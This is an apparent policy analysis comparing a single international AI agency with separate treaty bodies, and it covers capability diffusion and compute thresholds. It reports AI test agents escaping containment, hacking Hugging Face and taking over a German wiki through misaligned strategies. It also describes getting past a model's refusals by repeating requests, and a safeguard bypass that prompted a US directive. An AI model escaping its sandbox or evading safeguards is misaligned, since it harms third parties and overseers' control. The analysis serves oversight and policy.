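Separate bodies also ease what Cihon and colleagues call the dilemma of breadth and depth. Strict agreements attract few members, so agreements that every state will sign tend to demand little. The negotiators of the Paris Agreement, for example, limited its legal duties so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. With separate AI bodies, every state could take part in assessment while a smaller group accepted inspections.

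The need for different members and votes is a good argument for different boards, but one organisation can have several. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, has a conference of all its members, a Board of 35 governments and a professional staff.

The objection is that small states cannot staff many forums. Each one requires travel, monitoring and reports from a government, and Cihon and colleagues add that the organisations themselves would compete for scarce machine-learning experts. Suppose a ministry has two AI officials and sends one of them to four bodies that each meet twice a year. If each meeting takes three weeks including preparation, the eight meetings take 24 of the roughly 90 weeks the two officials together work in a year, or more than a quarter.

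Some technical meetings attract poorer countries. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that 29 of the 42 national delegations at a June International Telecommunication Union (ITU) meeting on security standards came from countries that borrow from the World Bank. But only 17 of the 48 countries that the World Bank counts in sub-Saharan Africa sent delegations, and attendance does not show who influenced the text.

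Separate bodies can reduce these burdens by sharing services. The Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions, three treaties on hazardous waste and chemicals, share a secretariat, and since 2013 their parties have held the three conferences back to back. AI bodies under one treaty could meet in the same fortnight and use one reporting form. In a regime complex, nobody can impose a common calendar, so the objection is much stronger there.

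### When one job bends another

The World Bank lends to governments, and for years it also ranked them in *Doing Business*, a report on how easy each country made it to run a company. In 2021 WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank had hired to investigate, found that staff had altered data so that China kept 78th place in the 2018 edition instead of falling to 85th. When they did so, the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital. One of the leaders the firm criticised rejected its findings, but the Bank stopped publishing *Doing Business*. An AI agency that relied on American and Chinese contributions would face a similar temptation when it assessed American and Chinese models.

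The objection to separate bodies is that funding and compliance work better when they are linked. A fund that has to wait for another organisation's verdict may keep paying a country that is cheating for months. A single agency could notice that a country had missed a report, find out that its only expert had resigned, and pay for a replacement. The IAEA links funding and compliance, because its Board can reduce technical aid to a state that breaks the rules. In March 2007, after the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, the Board froze or limited 22 aid projects there.

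However, two bodies can also link their decisions if they share information and the treaty specifies what follows from a breach. Under the ozone treaty, for example, Russia's aid depended on its answers to a committee that controlled no money. A single agency would be faster, but its staff might excuse a missed report as an oversight to protect a project they had spent years on. Speed matters less here than in an emergency, because a fund can pay in instalments and release each one only after a compliance check.

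### Starting one body at a time

The UN Scientific Panel published its first report within a year of its creation, although governments had not agreed on inspections. It could not have done so if it had been part of an agency that also needed an agreement on inspectors.

Large negotiations can take many years. Cihon and colleagues note that the Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to cut them by 38%. This comparison exaggerates the effect of extra members, because the later talks also covered services and intellectual property. But talks to create an AI agency with several functions would also have to cover too many subjects at once.

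The objection is that governments will create the popular bodies and never get to the difficult ones, leaving gaps and blurring responsibility. Two international groups already assess AI and a forum meets yearly, but no international body judges compliance. In an opinion article for IPS Journal, a former chief of staff at the OECD repeats the adage that "when everyone is in charge, no one is". The article reports that at the Security Council's September meeting, many members insisted that the Council should not intrude on other UN agencies' work on AI.

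The article calls for one international body that would set standards, keep compulsory risk registers and coordinate responses to emergencies. The body's independent technical arm could work like the one that assesses countries under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, where members approve each assessment by "consensus minus one", so no single country, including the one criticised, can block a report.

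The article cites the International Energy Agency, founded after the 1973 oil shock, and the Financial Action Task Force as evidence that governments can act fast. Both began with a narrow task, so they are better evidence for quickly creating a specialised body than for creating one with many functions. The article also concedes that few countries have an AI ministry to represent them, a handicap for any of the designs.

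A single agency can postpone the difficult work too. The IAEA dates from 1957 but gained substantive powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, according to *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024). Under either design, governments can reduce the gaps by naming someone responsible for each job from the start. For example, a secretariat could receive incident reports until an inspectorate was ready.

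### When one body fails

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) compare AI governance to the internet, which has no central governing body and can route messages around a broken connection. They describe how the G7 wrote a code of conduct for generative AI in 2023, the OECD developed a way for companies to report on it, and dozens of other governments joined a group to support it. They expect some efforts to overlap and some to fail, but see the overlaps as natural experiments that show which approaches work.

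The comparison is less convincing for bodies with legal powers. A message can travel over another cable when one breaks, but a discussion forum cannot carry out inspections when a government blocks the only inspectorate. Protection against failure requires at least two bodies able to do the same job. Giving four jobs to four bodies does not provide this, although it may keep one body's failure from disrupting the others.

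One objection is that damage would spread even between separate bodies, because assessors need inspectors' data. If the inspectorate failed or refused to share its records, the assessors would lose access to logs and test results. The head of a single agency could order one department to give them to another.

But a separate body can sometimes collect information that an inspectorate cannot. In 1975 the FAA, the American aviation regulator, invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots feared that it would punish them. NASA, which had no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976, and it removes names before sharing the lessons. AI engineers might also report near misses more openly to scientists than to inspectors. When developers must give information to inspectors, a treaty could require the inspectorate to remove trade secrets and pass the technical findings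 to the assessors.

Separate boards within one organisation can also keep a failure in one part from spreading to the others. In December 2019 the WTO's appeals body lost its quorum because the United States had blocked new appointments. The organisation still reviews trade policies and hosts negotiations, but a government that loses a case can now appeal to a body that cannot hear it. The WTO, which Cihon and colleagues present as their main example of centralised power, shows that one powerful member can disable a central organisation's compliance work while its other work continues.

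The risk of capture also doesn't clearly favour either design. Cihon and colleagues warn that a single agency gives lobbyists one target, but also that when there are many forums, rich governments and companies can send people to all of them more easily than poorer ones can. Small elected committees with rules on conflicts of interest would help in both cases.

### The nuclear agency as a test of combination

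The IAEA, which promotes nuclear technology, sets safety standards and inspects, began as a compromise. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international authority control of nuclear raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a study which concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to secure American dominance. The IAEA, which governments created eleven years later, could help states develop civilian nuclear power and check that they did not use the help for weapons, but it could not own their reactors or prevent them from building more.

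Some governments have decided against combining promotion and regulation at home. The US Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, largely because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments negotiated at the IAEA and adopted in 1994, requires each party to separate its nuclear regulator from the bodies that promote nuclear energy. The IAEA itself still does both kinds of work. Its conflict is milder because it does not license reactors, but its inspectors report on countries that its other staff are helping.

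In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that appeared to be a secret reactor. In November 2008, while inspectors were still investigating the site, the IAEA's Board approved a project to help Syria study locations for a nuclear power station. The United States objected, while many developing countries defended Syria's right to aid. The inspectors continued, and in May 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. The aid project was embarrassing, but it does not seem to have softened the agency's conclusion.

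The agency's worst failure was missing Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991. Its inspectors visited Iraqi sites regularly but did not discover the programme because they mostly checked the material that Iraq had declared. Separating promotion from inspection would not have helped. In 1997 the Board approved a model agreement giving inspectors wider access, but each state can decide whether to accept it.

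The IAEA also shows the value of shared expertise. In 1992 its scientists analysed plutonium from North Korea and found that the results did not match the country's declaration. Since September 2022 the agency has kept experts at Ukraine's Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Its first mission there included specialists in safety, physical security and inspection, so one organisation could examine both the danger of an accident and the nuclear material, whereas two agencies would have had to negotiate separate access through a front line.

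The combination also helps politically, because developing countries that get technical help from the agency that inspects them have a reason to support its budget. In an AI agency, access to computing power or training could create the same incentive. But companies are already spreading AI without an international agency to promote it, so governments could leave promotion out of the agency's work and pay for access through a fund. It makes more sense to combine safety standards with inspection, because both need people who understand how models fail.

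Even the IAEA relies on another body for part of the compliance process. Its Board judges whether a state has broken its commitments, then reports serious breaches to the Security Council. The Board reported North Korea in April 1993. The Council asked the country to cooperate but imposed no sanctions, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Board reported Syria in June 2011, but Russia and China opposed action and the Council did nothing. An AI agency that relied on the Council would have the same problem, since the United States and China both have vetoes.

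### Published positions

Cihon and colleagues leave open the choice between the designs. They think a central body with a manageable set of issues and room to adapt could be better than today's fragmented institutions, but a badly designed one could be worse because it might block later attempts. They suggest monitoring whether existing institutions contradict one another, cooperate, and fill gaps on their own. Since 2020, governments have filled some of the gaps in assessment, with the UN Panel and the testing network, but not the gaps in incident reporting or judgment. Their framework therefore gives some support for creating a new compliance body and less for replacing the assessors.

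Roberts and colleagues prefer to strengthen existing institutions. They argue that an IAEA for AI would need unprecedented powers, including access to companies' work, and that companies would have strong commercial reasons to influence it. They think a handful of new specialised bodies would be more realistic but could fragment the field further. They would start with the OECD, which could rank countries and publish indicators of good governance. If the G20 commissioned this work, countries outside the OECD might be more willing to accept the results.

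The proposal is modest enough to start without a treaty, but indicators only influence governments that care about their ranking. Roberts and colleagues themselves report that fewer than a quarter of the states that adopted UNESCO's AI recommendation had worked with UNESCO on the tools to implement it. They also argue that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear technology. That is true of published models but not of the most advanced chips, most of which come from one manufacturer.

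Kerry and colleagues go further in defending the present arrangement and consider consolidation premature. Their best evidence is how quickly the G7 process began, within months of ChatGPT's release. But the process produced a voluntary code, and writing one quickly is not evidence that a network can also judge a company that ignores it. Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which published the article, and they and Google are members of its partner institute in Brussels. The institutes disclose this and say it does not influence their findings.

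Singapore has proposed something closer to the ozone design. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that states should negotiate a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. Biometric Update reports that he pointed to the ITU for technical standards and to the IAEA for verification. The convention would therefore connect two different kinds of institution. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration supporting it. The proposal leaves open whether an international body could enforce anything itself or would rely on governments to do so.

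The IPS Journal article and the 2023 proposal by OpenAI's founders support one strong agency, as does UN Secretary-General António Guterres, according to Kerry and colleagues. The best argument for a single agency is that everyone would know which body to contact.

### The Hugging Face breach

The table compares how three arrangements would handle one event, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents. The last two columns are thought experiments.

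| | Today | Thought experiment: four bodies under one treaty | Thought experiment: one agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it | The two companies, then the public | The secretariat, which alerts the other bodies | The agency's incident desk |
| Who judges it | OpenAI reviews itself; a Californian court may rule | The national regulator judges the company; a committee judges the state | The national regulator judges the company; the agency's board judges the state |
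| Who pays | Undecided | OpenAI for losses; the fund for repairs in poorer countries | OpenAI for losses; the agency's budget for repairs in poorer countries |
| Who convenes | Whichever forum chooses to | The secretariat calls the parties | The agency calls its board |

#### What happened under today's arrangements

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it before anyone had publicly identified the attacker. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. The statement and its July updates describe reviews by OpenAI's own safety committees and work with outside security advisers and the non-profits METR and Redwood Research. They do not mention notifying any public authority. A public monitor recorded the breach the same day in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), but only after the news had broken.

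Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping from test environments. Other organisations found out later that the models had affected them too. By 25 September OpenAI had notified dozens of them, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*, and it generally withholds their names.

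The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents may not have covered the breach, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market, as Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI did file a report about a different incident, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when it received that report.

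The EU's code of practice, which explains how companies can follow the Act, sets a deadline of 2 to 15 days for reporting an incident, depending on how serious it is (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025)). If the deadline had applied from 21 July, even the longest limit would have required a report by 5 August. OpenAI published its full technical account three weeks after that date.

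Nobody with authority over OpenAI carried out the first investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis but limited it to events from 7 to 13 July. This excluded the warning signs from earlier weeks. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI first treated the breach mainly as a security problem and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

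In the United States, California then opened an investigation in September and later subpoenaed OpenAI, while the Federal Trade Commission was also examining major developers, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. California sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI failed to prevent the attack, deceived the public and withheld details of other incidents. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replies that it has investigated openly, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

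The case relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, so the court may not decide how a developer should isolate dangerous tests. California wants OpenAI to repay people and organisations that lost money, and to pay $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, but the court could count them differently.

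No international body called an emergency meeting about the breach. The Security Council discussed AI in general about ten weeks later, and the General Assembly has planned an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December.

#### Thought experiment: four bodies under one treaty

Suppose the United States had joined a treaty that creates a scientific panel, a fund, a compliance committee and a secretariat under a conference of parties. The treaty requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, including those during internal tests, and lets victims report them too.

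Hugging Face could have alerted the secretariat before anyone knew who the attacker was. The secretariat could then have asked all leading developers to check the tests they were running, and OpenAI might have identified its agents sooner. The secretariat would also have needed mandatory reporting of near misses to learn of the earlier warning signs.

The American regulator would judge OpenAI, and the compliance committee would examine whether the regulator had enforced the treaty's rules on isolating tests. The scientific panel would study why the agents acted as they did. Unlike METR and Redwood Research, it would choose which weeks to examine, but it would need OpenAI's logs. If the treaty did not say who could request them, the panel and the committee might each wait for the other to ask, or both might request the same records.

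OpenAI should still be the one to compensate Hugging Face, because developers would have less reason to prevent damage if a fund paid for it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that national nuclear laws often make a plant's operator liable and require insurance. The fund could help public institutions in poorer countries check and repair their systems once the secretariat had told it which countries needed help.

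The secretariat could call an extraordinary meeting, but bringing all the parties together would take time. The parties to the ozone treaty left half the seats on their compliance committee empty for more than six months before they met to fill them. The AI treaty would therefore need a small standing group of governments that could meet within days.

#### Thought experiment: one agency

Suppose that one agency did all this work, with the same members, budget and reporting rules. The developers would still get the same request to check their tests, so nobody would learn of the breach sooner. The advantage would come afterwards, when one team could collect the logs for both the scientific study and the compliance case, and the agency's head could settle a dispute over access the same day.

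The agency's board could also meet quickly. The IAEA's Board held an emergency meeting three days after Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. An AI board with similar rules could have met before the end of July, although its members might have disagreed about what to do.

The agency would have more trouble judging the breach fairly. If its inspectors had approved OpenAI's test environment in the spring, they would now have to investigate whether they had missed something. The US Congress dealt with a similar conflict in 1975, when it made the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. The AI agency could ask outside investigators to examine its inspections, but those investigators would need a guaranteed budget and the right to publish without the director's approval.

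The agency would make emergency payments quickly because it would not have to apply to a separate fund. But the money would come from the same budget as the inspectors' salaries, and a series of expensive incidents could leave the agency with fewer people to prevent the next one. Governments could avoid this by setting up a separate emergency account that the director could not use for anything else.

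## How fast capabilities spread, and whether separate bodies can keep up

Even an agency whose board could meet within days would act too late if the capability behind an incident had already spread. The time available depends on how fast the leading models gain new capabilities (progress at the frontier) and how fast existing capabilities spread to other people (diffusion). The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability.

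The pace of frontier progress and the speed at which abilities spread can change separately. If developers stopped improving their best models, today's abilities would keep spreading. If frontier progress sped up while the lag stayed at four months, more powerful abilities would become widely available each year, and governments would still have only four months to prepare for each one.

### Four channels

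Capabilities spread most visibly when a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters). After that, the developer can never withdraw the model or control who uses it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute. Safeguards inside the model offer little protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused the institute's hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

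Capabilities also spread when training becomes cheaper. A second developer can use better methods than the first, or can train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. *The Shift*, by Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, notes that distillation lets competitors reproduce part of a leading model's performance without paying the full cost of training.

Lower prices help people who already have access to a capability but cannot afford many attempts. AISI estimated that one full-length attempt at its simulated attack on a corporate network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic. The same attempt cost $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures use advertised prices, and V4-Pro did not get as far into the attack. But on shorter tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, the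 cost per task was $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro.

Theft can remove the lag for the thief. Recorded Future repeats a single-source claim that the White House suspected a "China-linked group" of having gained access to Claude Mythos Preview. The claim is weak evidence, and using a model without permission is different from possessing its weights. But a thief would have good reason to keep stolen weights secret, so studies of published models would not detect this kind of spread.

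### Measuring the lag

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. They used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open model and found the most recent date on which no closed model was clearly better. For example, if the best open model on 1 March matched the best closed model of the previous 1 November, the lag for 1 March was four months.

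Because the scores are uncertain, Edwards and Emberson recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations, which is a generous test. When they instead required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the average lag rose to six months.

The true gap may be even larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. The index also leaves out models without enough public results, and companies do not always release their best models.

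AISI measured hacking skills directly by giving each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, ranging from exercises for a technically trained beginner to problems for someone with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the leading closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro, from April, was five months behind. On the longer simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older, but AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

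| What the researchers compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's index, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI's short hacking tasks, 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack, 2026 | almost 7 months |
| AISI's internal hacking tests, January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |

The overall lag has grown slightly since Epoch AI's earlier estimate of three months, while the lag on hacking has shrunk. The lag varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of IKEA furniture. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put the overall lag at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

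A later test suggests the hacking gap may have widened again. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. AISI had warned that its July figures could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

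Neither estimate measures danger in general. Epoch AI's index averages many skills, so an open model could match a closed one overall and still be much worse at the skill an attacker needs. AISI tested only hacking and says its results can't be used to draw conclusions about other capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Harm also depends on the target, since a hospital with unpatched software may be vulnerable to a model well behind the frontier.

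Both studies also measure the lag from the date a company releases a model. Anthropic had Mythos Preview before announcing it, and a government that tests models before release would have more time than the published lags suggest.

### How compute thresholds age

A treaty that uses training compute to decide which models it covers has to allow for falling costs. Suppose the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years it has fallen by a factor of *g*<sup>*t*</sup>, so the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

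*t* = ln 10 / ln *g*

The table applies this formula to three estimates of *g*. The last column shows how much compute a developer would need after two years for a capability that originally took 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

| Yearly efficiency gain (*g*) | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 6 times | 15 months | 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
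| 60 times | 7 months | 2.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

The threefold estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Their range was 5 to 14 months, which means a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. A 2025 paper by Ho and other researchers combined results from many newer benchmarks and found a faster rate of about six times a year. The estimate of 60 times is the top of a range of 16 to 60 that Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher, calculated in late 2025 for models released since 2023. Scher called his work a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

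These estimates partly measure different things. The 2024 paper covers only the first and largest stage of training, while Scher included later stages and looked at how cheaply developers could catch up with an existing capability. Catching up is closer to what matters for diffusion, so greater uncertainty alone is not a good reason to dismiss the higher figure.

The rate can vary widely between pairs of models. According to Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher in December 2024 than GPT-4 had in March 2023, with about a sixth of the training compute, an efficiency gain of at least 2.8 times a year. Kimi K2.5 roughly matched GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be more than 100 times, but one pair of models is a poor basis for a trend, and Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative.

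At any of these rates, a fixed threshold soon misses capable models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Kimi K2.5, with 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, is below that threshold, although it scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126 for GPT-4, which is above the threshold with an estimated 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. V4-Pro is also just below the threshold. The European Commission can designate a model that is under the threshold, but its officials have to identify the model first.

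A higher threshold could miss capable models. Belfield's plan would start at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, that would cover xAI's Grok 4 but not GPT-5, which scored higher with about an eighth of the compute.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). A rule for the world's most advanced models can raise its threshold as developers use more compute. A rule against models that can help a novice attack a power grid has to lower its threshold, so it covers more developers every year. Toner notes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later.

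Governments could not keep a compute threshold up to date by lowering it through a procedure as slow as the ozone treaties' adjustments. If a change took a year and efficiency improved sixfold in that time, the new threshold would be six times too high when it took effect. Compute works better as an early filter, because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. Tests of the finished model should determine which duties apply, and regulators also need a way to test models below the threshold.

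### Adding up the institutional delay

Institutional delay includes waiting for a report, making a decision and having national governments carry it out. If a capability is equally likely to appear on any day between two annual reports, the average wait for the next report is six months. If open models took four months to catch up, the report would come out first only a third of the time. If they took seven months, it would come out first 58% of the time. Governments would still have to decide what to do after the report came out.

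Continuous monitoring would shorten the first wait. Agreeing on thresholds in advance would shorten the decision, since officials would only have to confirm that a test result met them. It would also shorten national action if each country had already given its regulator the necessary powers. The table adds these changes one at a time.

| Step | Annual cycle | With continuous monitoring | Also with thresholds and powers agreed in advance | Also with bodies working in parallel |
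|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and report | 6 months (average) | 1 month (assumed) | 1 month (assumed) | 1 month (assumed) |
| Decision | 3 months (assumed) | 3 months (assumed) | 2 weeks (assumed) | 2 weeks (assumed) |
| National action | 6 months (assumed) | 6 months (assumed) | 2 months (assumed) | 2 months, starting on the first day (assumed) |
| Total | 15 months | 10 months | 3½ months | 2 months |

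The annual cycle allows six months for national action, which matches the usual wait before an ozone adjustment becomes binding. The other assumptions are guesses that a government could replace with its own. In the last column, national regulators prepare their orders while the testers confirm the result, so the total is the time taken by the longer job instead of the sum of both.

On these assumptions, the annual cycle takes more than twice as long as even the seven-month lag. Monitoring alone does not shorten it enough. Also agreeing thresholds and powers in advance cuts the total to just under four months, leaving almost no room for a late report or a dispute about the test. Doing the work in parallel leaves about two months to spare.

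The savings depend on developers reporting a new capability promptly. If a company waited three months to tell anyone, the fastest procedure would take five months. An open-weight developer could also publish a model the same day it announced the model. For such a model, a deadline is useful only if it falls before release, even if a similar closed model has been on sale for months.

### How much of the delay comes from separation

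The totals above don't include time for passing a case between bodies. If the assessors passed their findings to a compliance committee, which passed its judgment to a conference of parties, and each transfer took two weeks, separation would add four weeks. A single agency would avoid these transfers, but it would still have to pass its decision to national regulators.

In the annual cycle, the single agency would therefore take 15 months instead of 16. Much more of the delay comes from the need for consent. Governments take nine of those months to agree on a measure and put it into national law, and combining the bodies would not make them agree sooner. Most of the remaining time comes from the reporting timetable, which would be no faster under a single agency that reported once a year.

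The comparison changes once governments have agreed in advance what to do. In the fastest procedure, the transfers would lengthen detection and decision from 1½ months to 2½, which is longer than the two months national regulators need to prepare. The total would rise from two months to 2½, so separation would account for a fifth of it. Separate bodies could recover most of that time by sending test results to the assessors, the committee and national regulators at the same time. The treaty would have to authorise this, because a testing body might otherwise hesitate to share a company's data.

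Governments would still have to consent to a restriction agreed in advance, just at an earlier date. They might negotiate for years about which test result should trigger it, while capabilities kept spreading. They would also have to accept more false alarms, because a quick decision is based on less evidence, a dilemma the UN Scientific Panel describes. If the restriction expired automatically, perhaps after 60 days, that would limit the harm from a mistake and give the assessors time to study the model properly.

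### Restricting access and preparing defences

Some measures can contain a capability only if a government acts before it spreads: blocking an open release, limiting a closed model to approved customers and protecting its weights from theft. Once the capability has spread, these measures can protect only newer models.

Defences remain useful after a capability has spread. An update that fixes a software flaw protects a hospital whether the attacker uses a closed, stolen or open-weight model. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. They argue that controlling diffusion blocks beneficial uses and becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced AI.

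Toner calls the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use this time to help operators of power grids and water systems improve their security, or to give makers of defensive software early access to the best models. Governments could also guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing to produce vaccines quickly. Toner offers these as illustrations and says that specialists should choose the actual measures.

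Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases so that it ends later. Researchers can also predict specific dangers earlier, for example by running trials that compare how well people complete a biology task with and without an AI model. The buffer then starts sooner, because governments can begin preparing before the capability is fully developed. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

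The argument is persuasive for misuse by criminals and terrorists, but Toner acknowledges that it has limits. Replacing old hospital equipment takes much longer than four to seven months. Someone could also discover a technique that suddenly makes published models much better at hacking, leaving defenders no buffer. And Toner does not apply the argument to models that escape human control, because society has little experience of adapting to that danger.

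The bodies also need to work at different speeds. A compliance body that can block a release must act before the capability spreads. A fund that pays for hospital security can take longer, although every month of delay leaves the hospitals exposed. Putting the two in one agency would not remove this difference, but if they were separate, governments could give the fund's board enough time to examine projects without making the compliance body wait.

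### Restricted release and scarce chips

Supporters of tighter controls can reply that governments can lengthen the four-month lag. If developers restrict access to their best models, competitors cannot easily use those models' answers for distillation. If governments also limit the supply of advanced chips, competitors have less computing power for training.

The formula for thresholds gives a rough estimate of how long a shortage of chips could delay a rival. Suppose export controls left the rival with a tenth of the compute that a leading developer had used to reach a capability. If efficiency tripled every year, the rival would need about 25 months to reach it, and if efficiency rose 60-fold every year, about 7 months. If the rival could also double its supply of compute every year, the 25 months would shrink to 15. The calculation treats compute as the only obstacle, but a rival may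 also lack skilled engineers or good data.

The observed lags show no consistent sign that controls are widening the gap. Kimi K2.5 roughly matched GPT-5 within six months despite using far less compute. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew from three months to four, but AISI's estimate of the lag on hacking fell after 2025. The gap might have been narrower without controls, but nobody has measured that.

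Toner thinks export controls can't stop someone from putting eight processors in a basement, but can realistically limit who builds clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. Export controls could therefore slow rivals at the frontier, but would do little to contain a dangerous capability once it needs only a few chips.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has the same weakness. Controls on nuclear weapons have required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. The controls were somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck. If a bomb needed less uranium every year, Toner writes, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

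Restricted release also leaves some defenders without access. A company can give its model to large software makers first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but a small water company in Kenya is unlikely to be included. Temporary restrictions are therefore most useful if somebody uses the extra months to fix the weaknesses the model has found and shares the fixes with organisations that cannot use the model.

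### The June 2026 directive

One government can restrict a closed model within days of its release, as the United States did in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its most powerful model, Mythos 5, with added safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Three days later Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those who work for Anthropic.

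An online service rarely knows each user's nationality, so Anthropic concluded that it had to disable both models for everyone, including Americans. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of government measures, lists the directive as in force on 12 June and revoked on 30 June.

The government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found the bypass. Anthropic said the letter gave no details and that it had received only verbal evidence. It reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor flaws, all already known publicly, and said other companies' models could find them without any bypass.

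Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not tell who was right. The company conceded that no developer could make safeguards impossible to bypass. It argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow weakness, almost all new releases would stop.

On 26 June officials allowed selected American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, and four days later they lifted the restrictions on both models. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that Anthropic had promised to address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. Neither the government nor Anthropic explained what had changed technically.

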